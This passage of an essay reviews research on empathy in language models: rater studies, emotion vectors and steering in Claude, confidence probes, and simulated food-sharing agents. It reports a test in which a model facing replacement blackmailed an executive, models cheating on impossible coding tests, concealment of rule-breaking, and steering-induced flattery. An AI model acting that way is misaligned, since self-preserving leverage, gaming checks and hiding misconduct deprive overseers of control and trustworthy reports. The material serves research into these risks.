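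In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in 2026, assessors still judged replies from newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more empathetic than doctors' replies on Reddit. GPT-5 scored lower on empathy than Gemini.

### The same words under two labels

Anat Perry argues that people value empathy partly because it requires some sacrifice from the giver. She and her colleagues tested how people's reactions to a reply depend on who they believe wrote it. Their paper, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds for a reply. Some believed an AI was writing it, and others believed another participant was. In fact a language model wrote every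 reply, so only the label could explain a difference between the groups.

People who thought a person had written the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic. On the same bell-curve assumption, someone who believed the author was human would give a higher score than someone who believed it was a machine about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 people and a different model and found a gap of 0.47. Zhao's participants found the replies empathic on average even when they believed a machine had written them.

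In later studies, Rubin and colleagues prompted the model to stress one part of empathy at a time. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label mattered for affective empathy and empathic concern (which the researchers call motivational empathy) but hardly at all for cognitive empathy. Zhao found the same pattern.

This needn't be prejudice against machines. Readers can tell whether "You must have felt humiliated" is true no matter who wrote it, because it describes their own feelings. But "My heart aches for you" describes the writer's feelings, so someone who doubts that machines have feelings has a good reason to believe it less when a machine wrote it.

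Some participants suspected, without any hint from the researchers, that AI had helped the supposed human, and they found the reply less empathic. Zhao's smaller sample showed no significant effect of this kind, and Zhao wonders whether people are becoming more tolerant of such help. The answer matters to anyone considering the psychologist Daryl Cameron's suggestion, in the Social Science Research Institute's *Q&A* (2026), that a person too tired to write another condolence message might use AI as a guide.

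Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person. Many chose to wait, expecting a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and leave them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. The magazine Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years. That figure is hard to take literally, because it is easy to say one would wait and most troubles will have changed by then. Some people chose to wait just so that a person would read what they had written, with no reply at all. This is more revealing, because a model could not meet that wish by wording its replies better.

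### Choosing a person and rating the machine higher

A model wrote all the replies that Rubin and colleagues' participants read. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) used replies from both people and GPT-4o, and always labelled them truthfully. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each one, they chose between two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI", received a reply from the source they chose and rated it. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received up to two real replies.

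| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | How often people chose a human | AI's lead in ratings, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Writers picked for quality, including crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults, about their own lives | Strangers recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

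The ratings in the table are for empathy, except in the first study, where they combine empathy with feelings such as comfort and connection. In the other three studies, the AI's replies also made people feel more heard.

People often want something for reasons that a quality rating doesn't measure, so this combination may not be the paradox that Wenger and colleagues call it. A grandmother may prefer her grandson's misspelt card to a much better one from a shop. Another possible explanation is that participants expected too little of the AI when they chose. If so, they should have chosen the AI deck more often as they read more of its replies, whereas people who care about the source would have kept choosing humans. Cameron says in the interview that people who use AI more often don't seem more willing to choose its empathy, which is slight evidence against the idea that people only need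 to get used to it.

The preference for people was fairly weak. Neither choice carried a penalty, and anyone curious about both decks would have drawn from both. In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. The AI's higher ratings should also be read with some caution, because people rated only the replies they had asked for. Those who most disliked the idea of machine empathy rated few or no AI replies, and the others may have chosen the AI when it suited what they wanted.

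The AI's lead also depended on who wrote the human replies, falling from 0.83 to 0.18 when the writers were picked for quality. Much of the advantage in the first two studies may therefore have come from comparing GPT-4o with research assistants who each had to write 40 sympathetic messages.

### Two experiments with a small label effect

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied both the real author and the authorship label. Their 100 texts offered advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People wrote half and GPT-4 wrote the other half. The researchers chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human. Each participant rated five texts on 5-point scales and saw the same label on all five.

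In both experiments, readers gave GPT-4's advice higher scores for overall quality, cognitive empathy and empathic concern, whatever the label. The real author made no significant difference to scores for affective empathy. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on any score. In the second, with 500, it significantly affected only overall quality and affective empathy. Festor and colleagues conclude that their work challenges earlier reports of a bias against AI.

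Their numbers support a milder conclusion. They counted a result as significant only if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Under the more common 5% threshold, the label would have had a significant effect on overall quality in the first experiment and on all four ratings in the second. Even in the first experiment, average scores were lower under the AI label than under the human label in all eight comparisons (four ratings for each kind of author).

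Many readers also missed the label. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 288 of 931 people because they couldn't correctly recall their instructions. In the second, the researchers repeated the label on every page with a picture of a person or a robot, and the significant effects appeared.

Readers were also judging advice to somebody else. If Perry is right, the label should matter less to them than to people who have just described their own trouble, as Rubin and colleagues' participants had.

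### Adding the two effects

A medical experiment with a very similar author's name makes the results easier to reconcile. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused 65 of the Reddit questions with the replies that Ayers and colleagues had collected. Each of 1,454 people imagined being the patient and read one reply, with either a true or a false label. Their average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

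| | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it | Readers believed a doctor wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrote it | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Doctor wrote it | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Averaging down the columns and across the rows gives a text effect of 1.02 points and a label effect of 0.30. The two effects simply added up, with no sign that the label mattered more for one kind of reply. When every label is true, as it usually should be in a clinic, the machine gains from its words and loses from its label:

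AI's lead = text effect − label effect = 1.02 − 0.30 = 0.72,

which is the gap between 3.30 and 2.58.

Ayers and colleagues hid who wrote each reply, so the gap they found comes mostly from the text. Rubin and colleagues used only replies written by a model, so they measured only the effect of the label. Wenger and colleagues used only true labels, so they measured the difference between the text and label effects. These results don't contradict each other. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, the significant label effects were 0.31 points for quality and 0.33 for affective empathy, close to the 0.30 in the medical experiment.

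AI replies don't always do better than human ones. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which truthfully labelled replies from people and an AI made recipients feel equally heard, so the benefit of the AI's wording and the harm from its label must have roughly cancelled out. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports that readers of therapy transcripts rated the AI higher when its authorship was hidden and the human therapists higher when it was revealed. In that case the label seems to have hurt the AI's ratings more than its wording helped them, perhaps because people expect more from a therapist than from a stranger on Reddit.

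### What the raters respond to

In all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies, participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones, although they knew which were which. Perry's argument depends on people recognising that empathy is effortless for a machine. Participants may have rated how much effort a person would have needed to write the same words, or they may not have thought about what writing involves for a machine. Still, apparent effort raised ratings of human replies more than those of AI replies, which fits Perry's view that effort means more from a person.

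Festor and colleagues' second experiment had a similarly odd result. Readers rated how much the author seemed to experience "similar emotions or situations" to the friend's. Those who believed an AI had written the advice gave it an average of 3.08 out of 5, just above the middle of the scale. Few of them can have thought that a language model had been through a break-up, so they were probably rating how the text sounded.

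In a study by Ruben and colleagues, research assistants who didn't know who had written each reply looked for features that might make it sound empathic. ChatGPT's replies contained more reassurance, more acknowledgement of the patient's feelings and more signs of attentive listening than the doctors' did. The assistants also rated how hurried each reply seemed on a scale from 1 to 3, and the doctors' replies averaged 2.42 while ChatGPT's averaged 1.11. ChatGPT is never busy, so a patient can infer less from its unhurried tone than from a busy doctor's.

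A reply can also sound empathic without showing an understanding of what somebody is afraid of. Ruben and colleagues reproduce a question from a 28-year-old man whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta. He had read that people whose condition goes untreated in infancy live to 35 on average, and he was panicking. The doctor who replied explained that the figure was for people who *never* get treatment, and that the man seemed to have avoided the complications that make the condition deadly. ChatGPT acknowledged his anxiety twice, described the condition and its treatment, and suggested that he might talk to a mental health professional, but didn't mention the figure that had frightened him.

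This doctor had noticed what the number meant to the patient, much as Halpern thinks an empathic doctor should. One exchange can't show that doctors generally do this better, and this reply was much longer than most of the doctors'. But a rater who isn't the patient can judge only whether the patient seems to have been understood. Even the patient might rate a warm reply highly and notice an hour later that he was still worried about being 35.

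### Giving a model an empathy questionnaire

Instead of comparing replies, researchers can also give a model a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure empathy in people. These questionnaires ask how far people agree with statements about themselves, for example that they find it easy to see things from someone else's point of view (cognitive empathy) or that other people's distress upsets them (affective empathy). Gleichgerrcht and Young's volunteers filled in a questionnaire of this general type.

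Developers could get a model to score high on the cognitive statements and lower on the affective ones just by training it to deny having feelings. Those scores would seem to fit a common view of machines, that they understand feelings without sharing them. If the developers instead trained the model to talk like a devoted nurse, its affective score would probably rise, but this alone wouldn't show that anything else about the model had changed.

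People's answers about themselves are imperfect too, since they may flatter themselves or remember badly, but they have a past to consult. Someone who agrees that other people's distress upsets her can remember being upset, and her sister can say whether it's true. Psychologists can also check whether high scorers behave differently from low scorers. These checks establish what a questionnaire's scores mean, but checks on people don't carry over to a model.

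A test with right answers gives better evidence. If a story leaves little doubt about what a character feels, and the model names the feeling correctly, it has done some of what cognitive empathy does, at least for that story. Researchers would have to write new stories to ensure that the answers weren't in the model's training data. No such test exists for affective empathy, because a person or a model could write any answer without feeling the emotion.

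### Beyond a single reply

Nearly all the replies in these experiments were short, written and one-off. The responders did not have to remember a week later that a patient's scan was due, or notice that he had stopped asking about it. Wenger and colleagues don't know how their results would change if people dealt with the same AI repeatedly, or if the human were a friend and not a stranger. Cameron suggests that people might accept clumsier empathy from a best friend because the friend knows them, but says it is an open question whether they would still want it when they badly needed support.

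The human writers also gave up very little. A research assistant who writes 40 messages about imaginary misfortunes isn't making a sacrifice for the people who will read them. These experiments therefore leave out the cases where Perry would expect people to have their greatest advantage. A fairer test of that advantage would compare what a person and a machine do for someone when helping conflicts with another aim.

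The replies in these experiments also involved no decisions. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, published in November 2026, argues that empathic wording and accountable care should be assessed separately. The war-crimes appeal shows why, since a rater who saw only GPT-4o's acknowledgement of the sympathetic facts could not have predicted its ruling.

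## What researchers find inside language models

Someone reading a sympathetic reply can't tell whether the model has only learned what such replies look like, or whether the user's distress changed something inside the model that then shaped the reply. Researchers can investigate this directly because they can record and change any number a network calculates. They have done this separately for emotion and uncertainty.

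A model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes each one in a few dozen successive *layers*. Every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token. This list, called a *vector*, defines a direction in a space with that many dimensions. If sadness corresponds to one direction, researchers can measure how strongly any token's vector points that way. They can also steer the model by adding more of that direction to the vectors, as Tak and colleagues did to see whether sadness changed the model's choice of urn.

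### Finding an emotion vector

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, which makes the model. Their method was roughly this:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. For each word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics about a character with that emotion. The stories could not use the word or a direct synonym.
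3. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They averaged this over each story, then over all 1,200 stories for that emotion.
4. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, leaving whatever was distinctive about this one.

In short,

emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity for all emotions.

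They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral conversations.

In a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active in passages that expressed the corresponding emotion. The vectors also respond to meaning, not only to emotional words. In one test, the researchers changed only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector grew less active, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers.

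In another version, the user was cheerful. They felt great, their pain had gone, and they wanted help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. Since the user had expressed no fear, the vector must have been responding to the danger they were in rather than to their mood.

### Preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. They had it choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and turned the choices into Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated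 the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74).

These correlations could arise because fraud is a hostile act and developers train models to refuse it. So for half of the activities, the researchers steered the model while it read about them, and they left the other half unsteered. Steering towards "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the scores work like chess ratings, an activity evenly matched with another before steering would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, the ones that correlated most strongly with preferences also changed them most.

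The vectors therefore influence the model's choices, but how they do so is less clear. Adding the bliss vector while a model reads about an activity might change its assessment of what the activity is like, rather than how much it favours pleasant activities.

### What happens before a sympathetic reply

When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" vector became active before the reply began and was active during it. Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote eight messages in moods that a good reply would not simply copy, including one from a user who had lost a job after fifteen years and one complaining that the model's last response was useless. In all eight cases, "loving" rose substantially from the end of the message to just before the reply. Across all the vectors, activity just before the reply correlated 0.87 with activity during it, compared with 0.59 for activity at the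 end of the user's message. The model seems to set its own emotional tone before it starts writing.

The model also represents the two speakers' emotions separately. The researchers generated conversations in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion, and found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, so activity along one gives almost no information about activity along the other. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant, and the model used much the same vectors for two characters called Person 1 and Person 2.

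Keeping track of who feels what is a large part of cognitive empathy, and this is good evidence that the model does it. The evidence for affective empathy is weaker. If a user's sadness produced something like sadness in the assistant, we might expect the two sets of vectors to overlap more. However, the vectors for the other speaker did seem to partly represent how the present speaker might react.

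One steering experiment suggests that "loving" may do no more than make the model's prose warmer, which would not be enough for empathic concern. A user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained how coincidences can mislead people and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. When steered strongly towards "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift and proposed painting scenes of hope. Somebody who cared about the user's welfare would want them to be less deluded. More generally, steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, and steering away made it harsher.

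The closest thing to concern in the model may be a combination of emotion vectors. When a user said they had given up family and friends for the AI, the "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active both before and after the training that turned the model into an assistant. After that training, "weary" and "gloomy" were more active and "elated" was less active, and the model told the user more directly that it was worried about them.

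### Desperation and blackmail

In a test of an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model played an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used the earlier version because the final one too often recognised that it was being tested. They steered with vectors 5% as large as the model's usual activity:

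| Steering | Runs in which the model blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

Adding a vector and subtracting it had opposite effects, which a crude disturbance of the network would probably not produce. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so an unpleasant emotion is not enough to increase it. Strong steering towards "angry" made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage.

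The vectors had similar effects on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when researchers steered it strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered it strongly towards it. In one example, the model steered towards "desperate" cheated in methodical prose with no visible emotion, so someone reading only the text would have missed the vector's influence.

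In these results, a concept affects how the model behaves, which is more than imitating outputs requires. Small models show such effects too. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found emotion vectors that changed behaviour in models with as few as 124 million adjustable numbers. A model that small can barely hold a conversation, so having emotion vectors is a fairly low standard.

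Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. The "desperate" vector might represent having few options and little time, because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris points out that steering the model towards "desperate" and steering it away from "calm" both led to cheating, but only the second made the writing frantic. This evidence is not decisive, since people can also be desperate without sounding frantic.

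Peiris also proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, concealed that it had broken rules. Anthropic studied those episodes with a different tool and found internal features for concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors stay flat, they do not capture something important, and a company that monitored only emotions would miss it. The contrast may matter less for the question of empathy, because seeing that one's options are running out is a large part of being desperate, in people as well.

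### Whether these count as emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and stress that these don't imply any subjective experience. Nicole Rust's essay in The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, defends this usage by comparing it with computer memory. People say a laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, without supposing that it experiences remembering. This is the functionalist reply again, and it leaves open how much of an emotion's role a system has to fill to count as having that emotion.

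The researchers also failed to find a lasting emotional state. Their vectors represent whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so while the model writes a story, they represent the character's emotions. To look for a lasting state, the team trained a classifier on dialogues in which a speaker had an emotion but might hide it or talk about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with under 7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

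Two psychologists, Goldenberg and Gross (2026), make the strongest criticism so far in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*. In their view, an emotion interprets a situation and reorganises how one deals with it, and neither function requires a body or even feeling. Fear, for example, narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions and creates a motive to escape, and these changes last until the threat has passed. They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting but deny that it does the reorganising, because each *forward pass*, the calculation that produces one token, has a fixed structure. They wrongly describe the blackmail result as if the researchers had raised "desperate" and lowered "calm" together, but this mistake does not affect their argument.

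They also object that each emotion in Claude has one consistent vector, whereas brain scans show that the same human emotion produces different patterns in different people and situations. But averaging Claude's activity over 1,200 stories gives one vector however much that activity varies between stories, so the vectors can't show whether it is more uniform than a brain's.

A language model's calculations run in a fixed order, but the information that flows through them varies with the text, which weakens the argument from fixed structure. For each new token, the model's *attention mechanism* draws on the model's activity at earlier tokens, and what it draws on depends on the content. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a model can track a character's emotional state by drawing on its earlier activity in this way, without keeping the state constantly active. Similarly, someone who reread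 an insulting letter before writing each line of a reply could keep the whole reply angry, even if their anger faded between lines.

That shows how such a network could have a lasting emotion, but not that Claude has one. Nobody in this exchange measured whether activating "afraid" makes the model attend more to threatening passages, or whether the change continues after the steering stops. In the blackmail test the researchers steered throughout, so the persistence came from the steering. A programming transcript without steering is more suggestive, because activation of "desperate" rose as the model's attempts failed and fell once a cheat had passed the tests, which is the kind of episode Goldenberg and Gross describe. But at each point the model may just have been registering anew that things were going badly.

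There is also some evidence that emotions affect how quickly a model acts. Every token takes about the same amount of calculation, but a model can write more or less reasoning before it acts. Peiris reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview towards negative emotions, it was more likely to stop and think and took fewer destructive actions, while steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common. Human emotions similarly speed up or slow down decisions. But steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait, also made the model more careful, so the effect isn't specific to emotion.

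### Emotion without character

Even a system with everything Goldenberg and Gross ask for might be a poor thing to rely on. A nurse who is moved by one patient on Monday and indifferent to the next on Tuesday has emotions, but patients want her to be dependably kind. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that emotion representations influence what current models do and argues that this falls short of character, which has three further requirements:

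- The system has to regulate some condition of its own, as a body regulates its temperature, so that events can be good or bad for *it*.
- Its emotional episodes have to build up into a history.
- It needs a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values.

Zare brings in character because emotions need a standard. Fear can be appropriate or inappropriate, but it can't be true or false the way a belief about a drug dose can. Zare takes the standard from Aristotle, who held that a good person feels the right things towards the right objects, at the right times and in the right way. The reply that praised a frightened user's prophetic paintings was warm, but it didn't meet this standard.

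The requirement of a history is the most doubtful. A person with severe amnesia may add nothing to their life story and still be reliably gentle. Similarly, a model's adjustable numbers stay the same from one conversation to the next, so they could hold a stable disposition without any memory of earlier conversations. Zare would want evidence that the disposition survives unfamiliar situations and changed incentives, which seems the right test for anyone who has to depend on it. The early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not have passed because its behaviour was too inconsistent. Without any steering, it resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs and declined in the rest.

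### Internal signs of error

An internal signal of doubt is easier to assess than an emotion, because researchers can check it against whether the answer was right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions by default, and that features that become active for a familiar person or thing suppress the refusal. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes that the refusal is sometimes suppressed when it shouldn't be. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, other researchers have found corresponding features in the small model Gemma 2 2B and confirmed their role by intervening on them, though only in English.

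This is close to the functionalist's description of felt doubt as a signal that a case is unfamiliar, combined with stopping. The mechanism's weakness is that a model can recognise a name without being able to answer the question. It may have been trained on hundreds of mentions of a researcher's name and still be unable to give the researcher's date of birth.

A more direct method is to train a *probe*, a simple formula that uses the network's activity to predict whether its answer will be right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained probes on three families of open models with about 7 or 8 billion adjustable numbers. They asked each model every question 50 times to measure how reliable it was on that question. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single direction in the activity had a correlation of 0.80 with this reliability, even though they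 hadn't asked the model how confident it was.

They found another direction that tracked the confidence the model stated when asked. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) below 0.04 in every layer. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, a similar comparison gave a cosine as low as −0.63, so the two directions partly opposed each other. Steering also raised the average confidence that Llama 3.1 8B stated on mathematics questions from 45% to 86%, or lowered it to 18%. The model wasn't solving the problems at the time, so its ability to solve them can't have changed.

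Other research mostly supports the finding that models' internal activity contains better information than their statements. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes were more accurate than stated confidence in all three subject areas tested. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found the same gap in a reasoning model, which in one example stated a confidence of 90 for a wrong answer. However, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that most tests use only one wording to ask for confidence, although the wording affects the answer. Some of the gap may therefore come from how researchers phrase the question.

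*Not One Belief* (2026) warns that probes can also mislead, because a probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. For instance, it might learn that questions about obscure prizes are hard, which is useful but isn't self-knowledge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a model's activity early in its reasoning added little to what the question's difficulty already predicted. But that activity did help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

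A probe can also detect an error in a model's working without being able to predict whether the model's final answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an early result with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large. Given one altered and one unaltered problem, a probe could tell which was which more than 98% of the time, but it could barely predict which altered problems the model would get wrong. The models' own confidence ratings didn't help either. The ratings were very high or very low, and the answers were wrong about equally often in both groups.

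### Whether the signal governs what a model does

Functional replication requires an internal signal of doubt to make the model hold back. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. They measured a model's confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen answer, then asked the same questions again with an added option not to answer. GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the time, and its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of when it would decline than the question's difficulty was. It was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

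They then steered Gemma 3 27B, which abstained 66.5% of the time when steered strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered strongly towards high confidence. This is fairly good evidence that something like confidence controls whether the model answers. It would be stronger if the researchers had not built their steering direction partly from the probability the model gave to abstaining, because adding such a direction would probably change abstention whatever else it represents.

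The signal was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. At the cautious extreme, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the confident extreme, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. Per hundred questions, the cautious extreme therefore produced about 29 fewer wrong answers but also about 30 fewer right ones, so the model would have done nearly as well by skipping questions at random.

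In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision considerably better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The four models that reason at length showed the same pattern as the four that don't.

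A model's ratings could predict its decisions very well even if they were only imprecise estimates of accuracy, because the model might withdraw every answer it rates below some level. To test this, Kumaran took the ratings from the models that don't reason at length and removed whatever they shared with the probabilities the models gave to their answers, which were a better guide to accuracy. What remained still predicted whether a model would withdraw an answer, but was barely better than chance at predicting whether the answer was correct. In two Gemma models, internal activity just after an answer reflected the later decision before the model was offered the choice.

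When one of these models says it is 90% confident, it means something closer to "I will stand by this" than "this has a 90% chance of being right." People sometimes use "I'm sure" in the same way, but a patient deciding whether to get a second opinion needs to know how likely the first one is to be right.

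## Attempts to build empathy and caution into machines

Measurements inside existing models can reveal only what training happened to produce. Engineers can also try to build a missing capacity, and success would show that machines can have it.

### Machines with something to lose

Damasio, who thinks that bodily responses guide people's decisions, has proposed giving machines a body to look after. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, start from *homeostasis*, the process by which living things keep conditions such as temperature and chemistry within survivable limits. On their account, feelings are how a creature with a mind registers the state of its body, so a robot that people keep charged, cool and repaired does not need them.

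Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes how the alternative might work. Engineers would build the robot from soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in its "skin" would register as damage. A neural network would learn to link outside events to the robot's internal condition, much as a network can learn which lip movements go with which sounds. The robot would then have to find its own ways to stay within safe limits, instead of following a list of instructions. Man and Damasio expect such machines to have "equivalents to feeling", which is a claim about function.

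Software could also be made vulnerable without a body. Crable writes in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that developers could program an AI to treat certain internal variables as its "health", which bad actions would upset and good actions would restore. Damasio has a US patent on the idea. A cut would damage the soft robot however people judged its behaviour, but if developers decide which actions hurt a program, its vulnerability is hard to distinguish from an ordinary system of rewards and penalties.

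*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), which Man and Damasio co-wrote, applies the idea to empathy. Developers have mostly tried to teach machines to predict feelings and perform sympathy. Sociopaths can also do this, so the likely result is something like a sociopath. Crable adds that an AI lacks even the fear for itself that a human sociopath has. Damasio proposes a machine that behaves "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

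### Agents that share food

Man has since tested a small part of this in simulation. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, took their set-up from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One simulated agent has food, and its partner has none and can't do anything. Each has either high or low energy, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at every step. The agent with the food can eat it or pass it on. It learns by trial and error, and its reward depends on its *drive*, a number that rises as its energy gets further from the ideal level:

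reward = constant × (drive before − drive after).

The researchers compared four versions. In the first, the agent could sense only its own energy, and in the second it could also sense its partner's. In the third, it couldn't sense its partner's energy, but the partner's drive counted towards its own:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

The fourth version combined the second and third. Agents in the first two hardly ever passed food. Agents in the third passed it often but blindly, so their partners got more than they needed. Agents in the fourth passed it mostly when the partner was low.

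A harder version came closer to how people read each other. The agent had to carry food along a row of five squares and could judge its partner's energy only from an outward "expression" made of five numbers. It first learned to work out its own energy from its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to its partner's. When the agent only perceived its partner's state, the pair survived for about 350 steps. A partner that starts at the ideal energy level and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the partner was getting almost no food. With the drives coupled, the pair survived for 2,147 steps on average, and with both perception and coupling, for up to 2,812.

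Yoshida and Man use "cognitive empathy" for perceiving the partner's state and "affective empathy" for coupling the agents' drives. Their results agree with the argument about sociopaths, but the reward design nearly guaranteed them. An agent that is rewarded only for looking after its own energy loses by giving food away, as the researchers' analysis of the first task shows. One extra term in a formula counts half the partner's drive as the agent's own, so the agent is rewarded for feeding its partner. This is closer to empathic concern than to shared feeling.

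In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) tried to build an agent that helps its partner without being rewarded for the partner's welfare. The agent compares plans only by its own predicted internal state, but its partner's distress raises its own. In a one-step choice between eating food and passing it on, the agent passes it when it weights its partner's distress at more than about 0.91 times its own. At a weight of 0.95, it passes the food and ends with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, while its partner ends with 0.44 instead of 0.19. The agent stopped helping when the link between its partner's distress and its own was cut or carried false information about the partner.

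This shows exactly which part of the program causes the helping, but the method differs only slightly from rewarding the agent for its partner's welfare. The agent's score includes the combined distress, so the score falls when the partner is hungry. Sanyal does not claim that the agent has empathy.

Whether the agent helped also depended on how much energy it needed. In a second task, it had to fetch food and carry it down a corridor. When moving and staying alive used little energy, it helped at every coupling strength from 0.25 to 1. When they used more, it didn't help at any strength. Perhaps no plan could have delivered the food in time, in which case more concern would have made no difference. Anyone who hopes to rely on such a link would want to know how it performs when resources are scarce, but this experiment doesn't show whether the agent was unwilling or unable to help.

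### Protection at our expense

A machine that has to preserve itself may do so at people's expense. Man and Damasio anticipated this worry and, as quoted in Science News, answered that such robots would be safe if they also had empathy, with "an obligatory link" between their own feelings and other people's. The researchers suggest two rules for robots, to feel good and to feel empathy. Science News calls this a bit optimistic.

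In the food-sharing experiment, the link gave the partner's drive a weight of 0.5. An agent with that weight would let its partner's drive rise by nearly two units to keep its own from rising by one. Few hospitals would accept that from a robot caring for a patient. A weight above 1 would put the patient first, but the weight is useful only if the robot measures the patient's state correctly.

The comparison with sociopaths counts against the proposal, because a system with nothing to lose has no selfish motive for harming people. Man and Damasio would give it one and rely on the link to restrain it. If the link failed, the machine would be much more like a sociopath than one that had never had anything at stake. Self-protective behaviour can already appear without anyone designing it, as in the blackmail test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown might only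 encourage it to avoid detection, and a machine built to fear for its survival would face that threat constantly.

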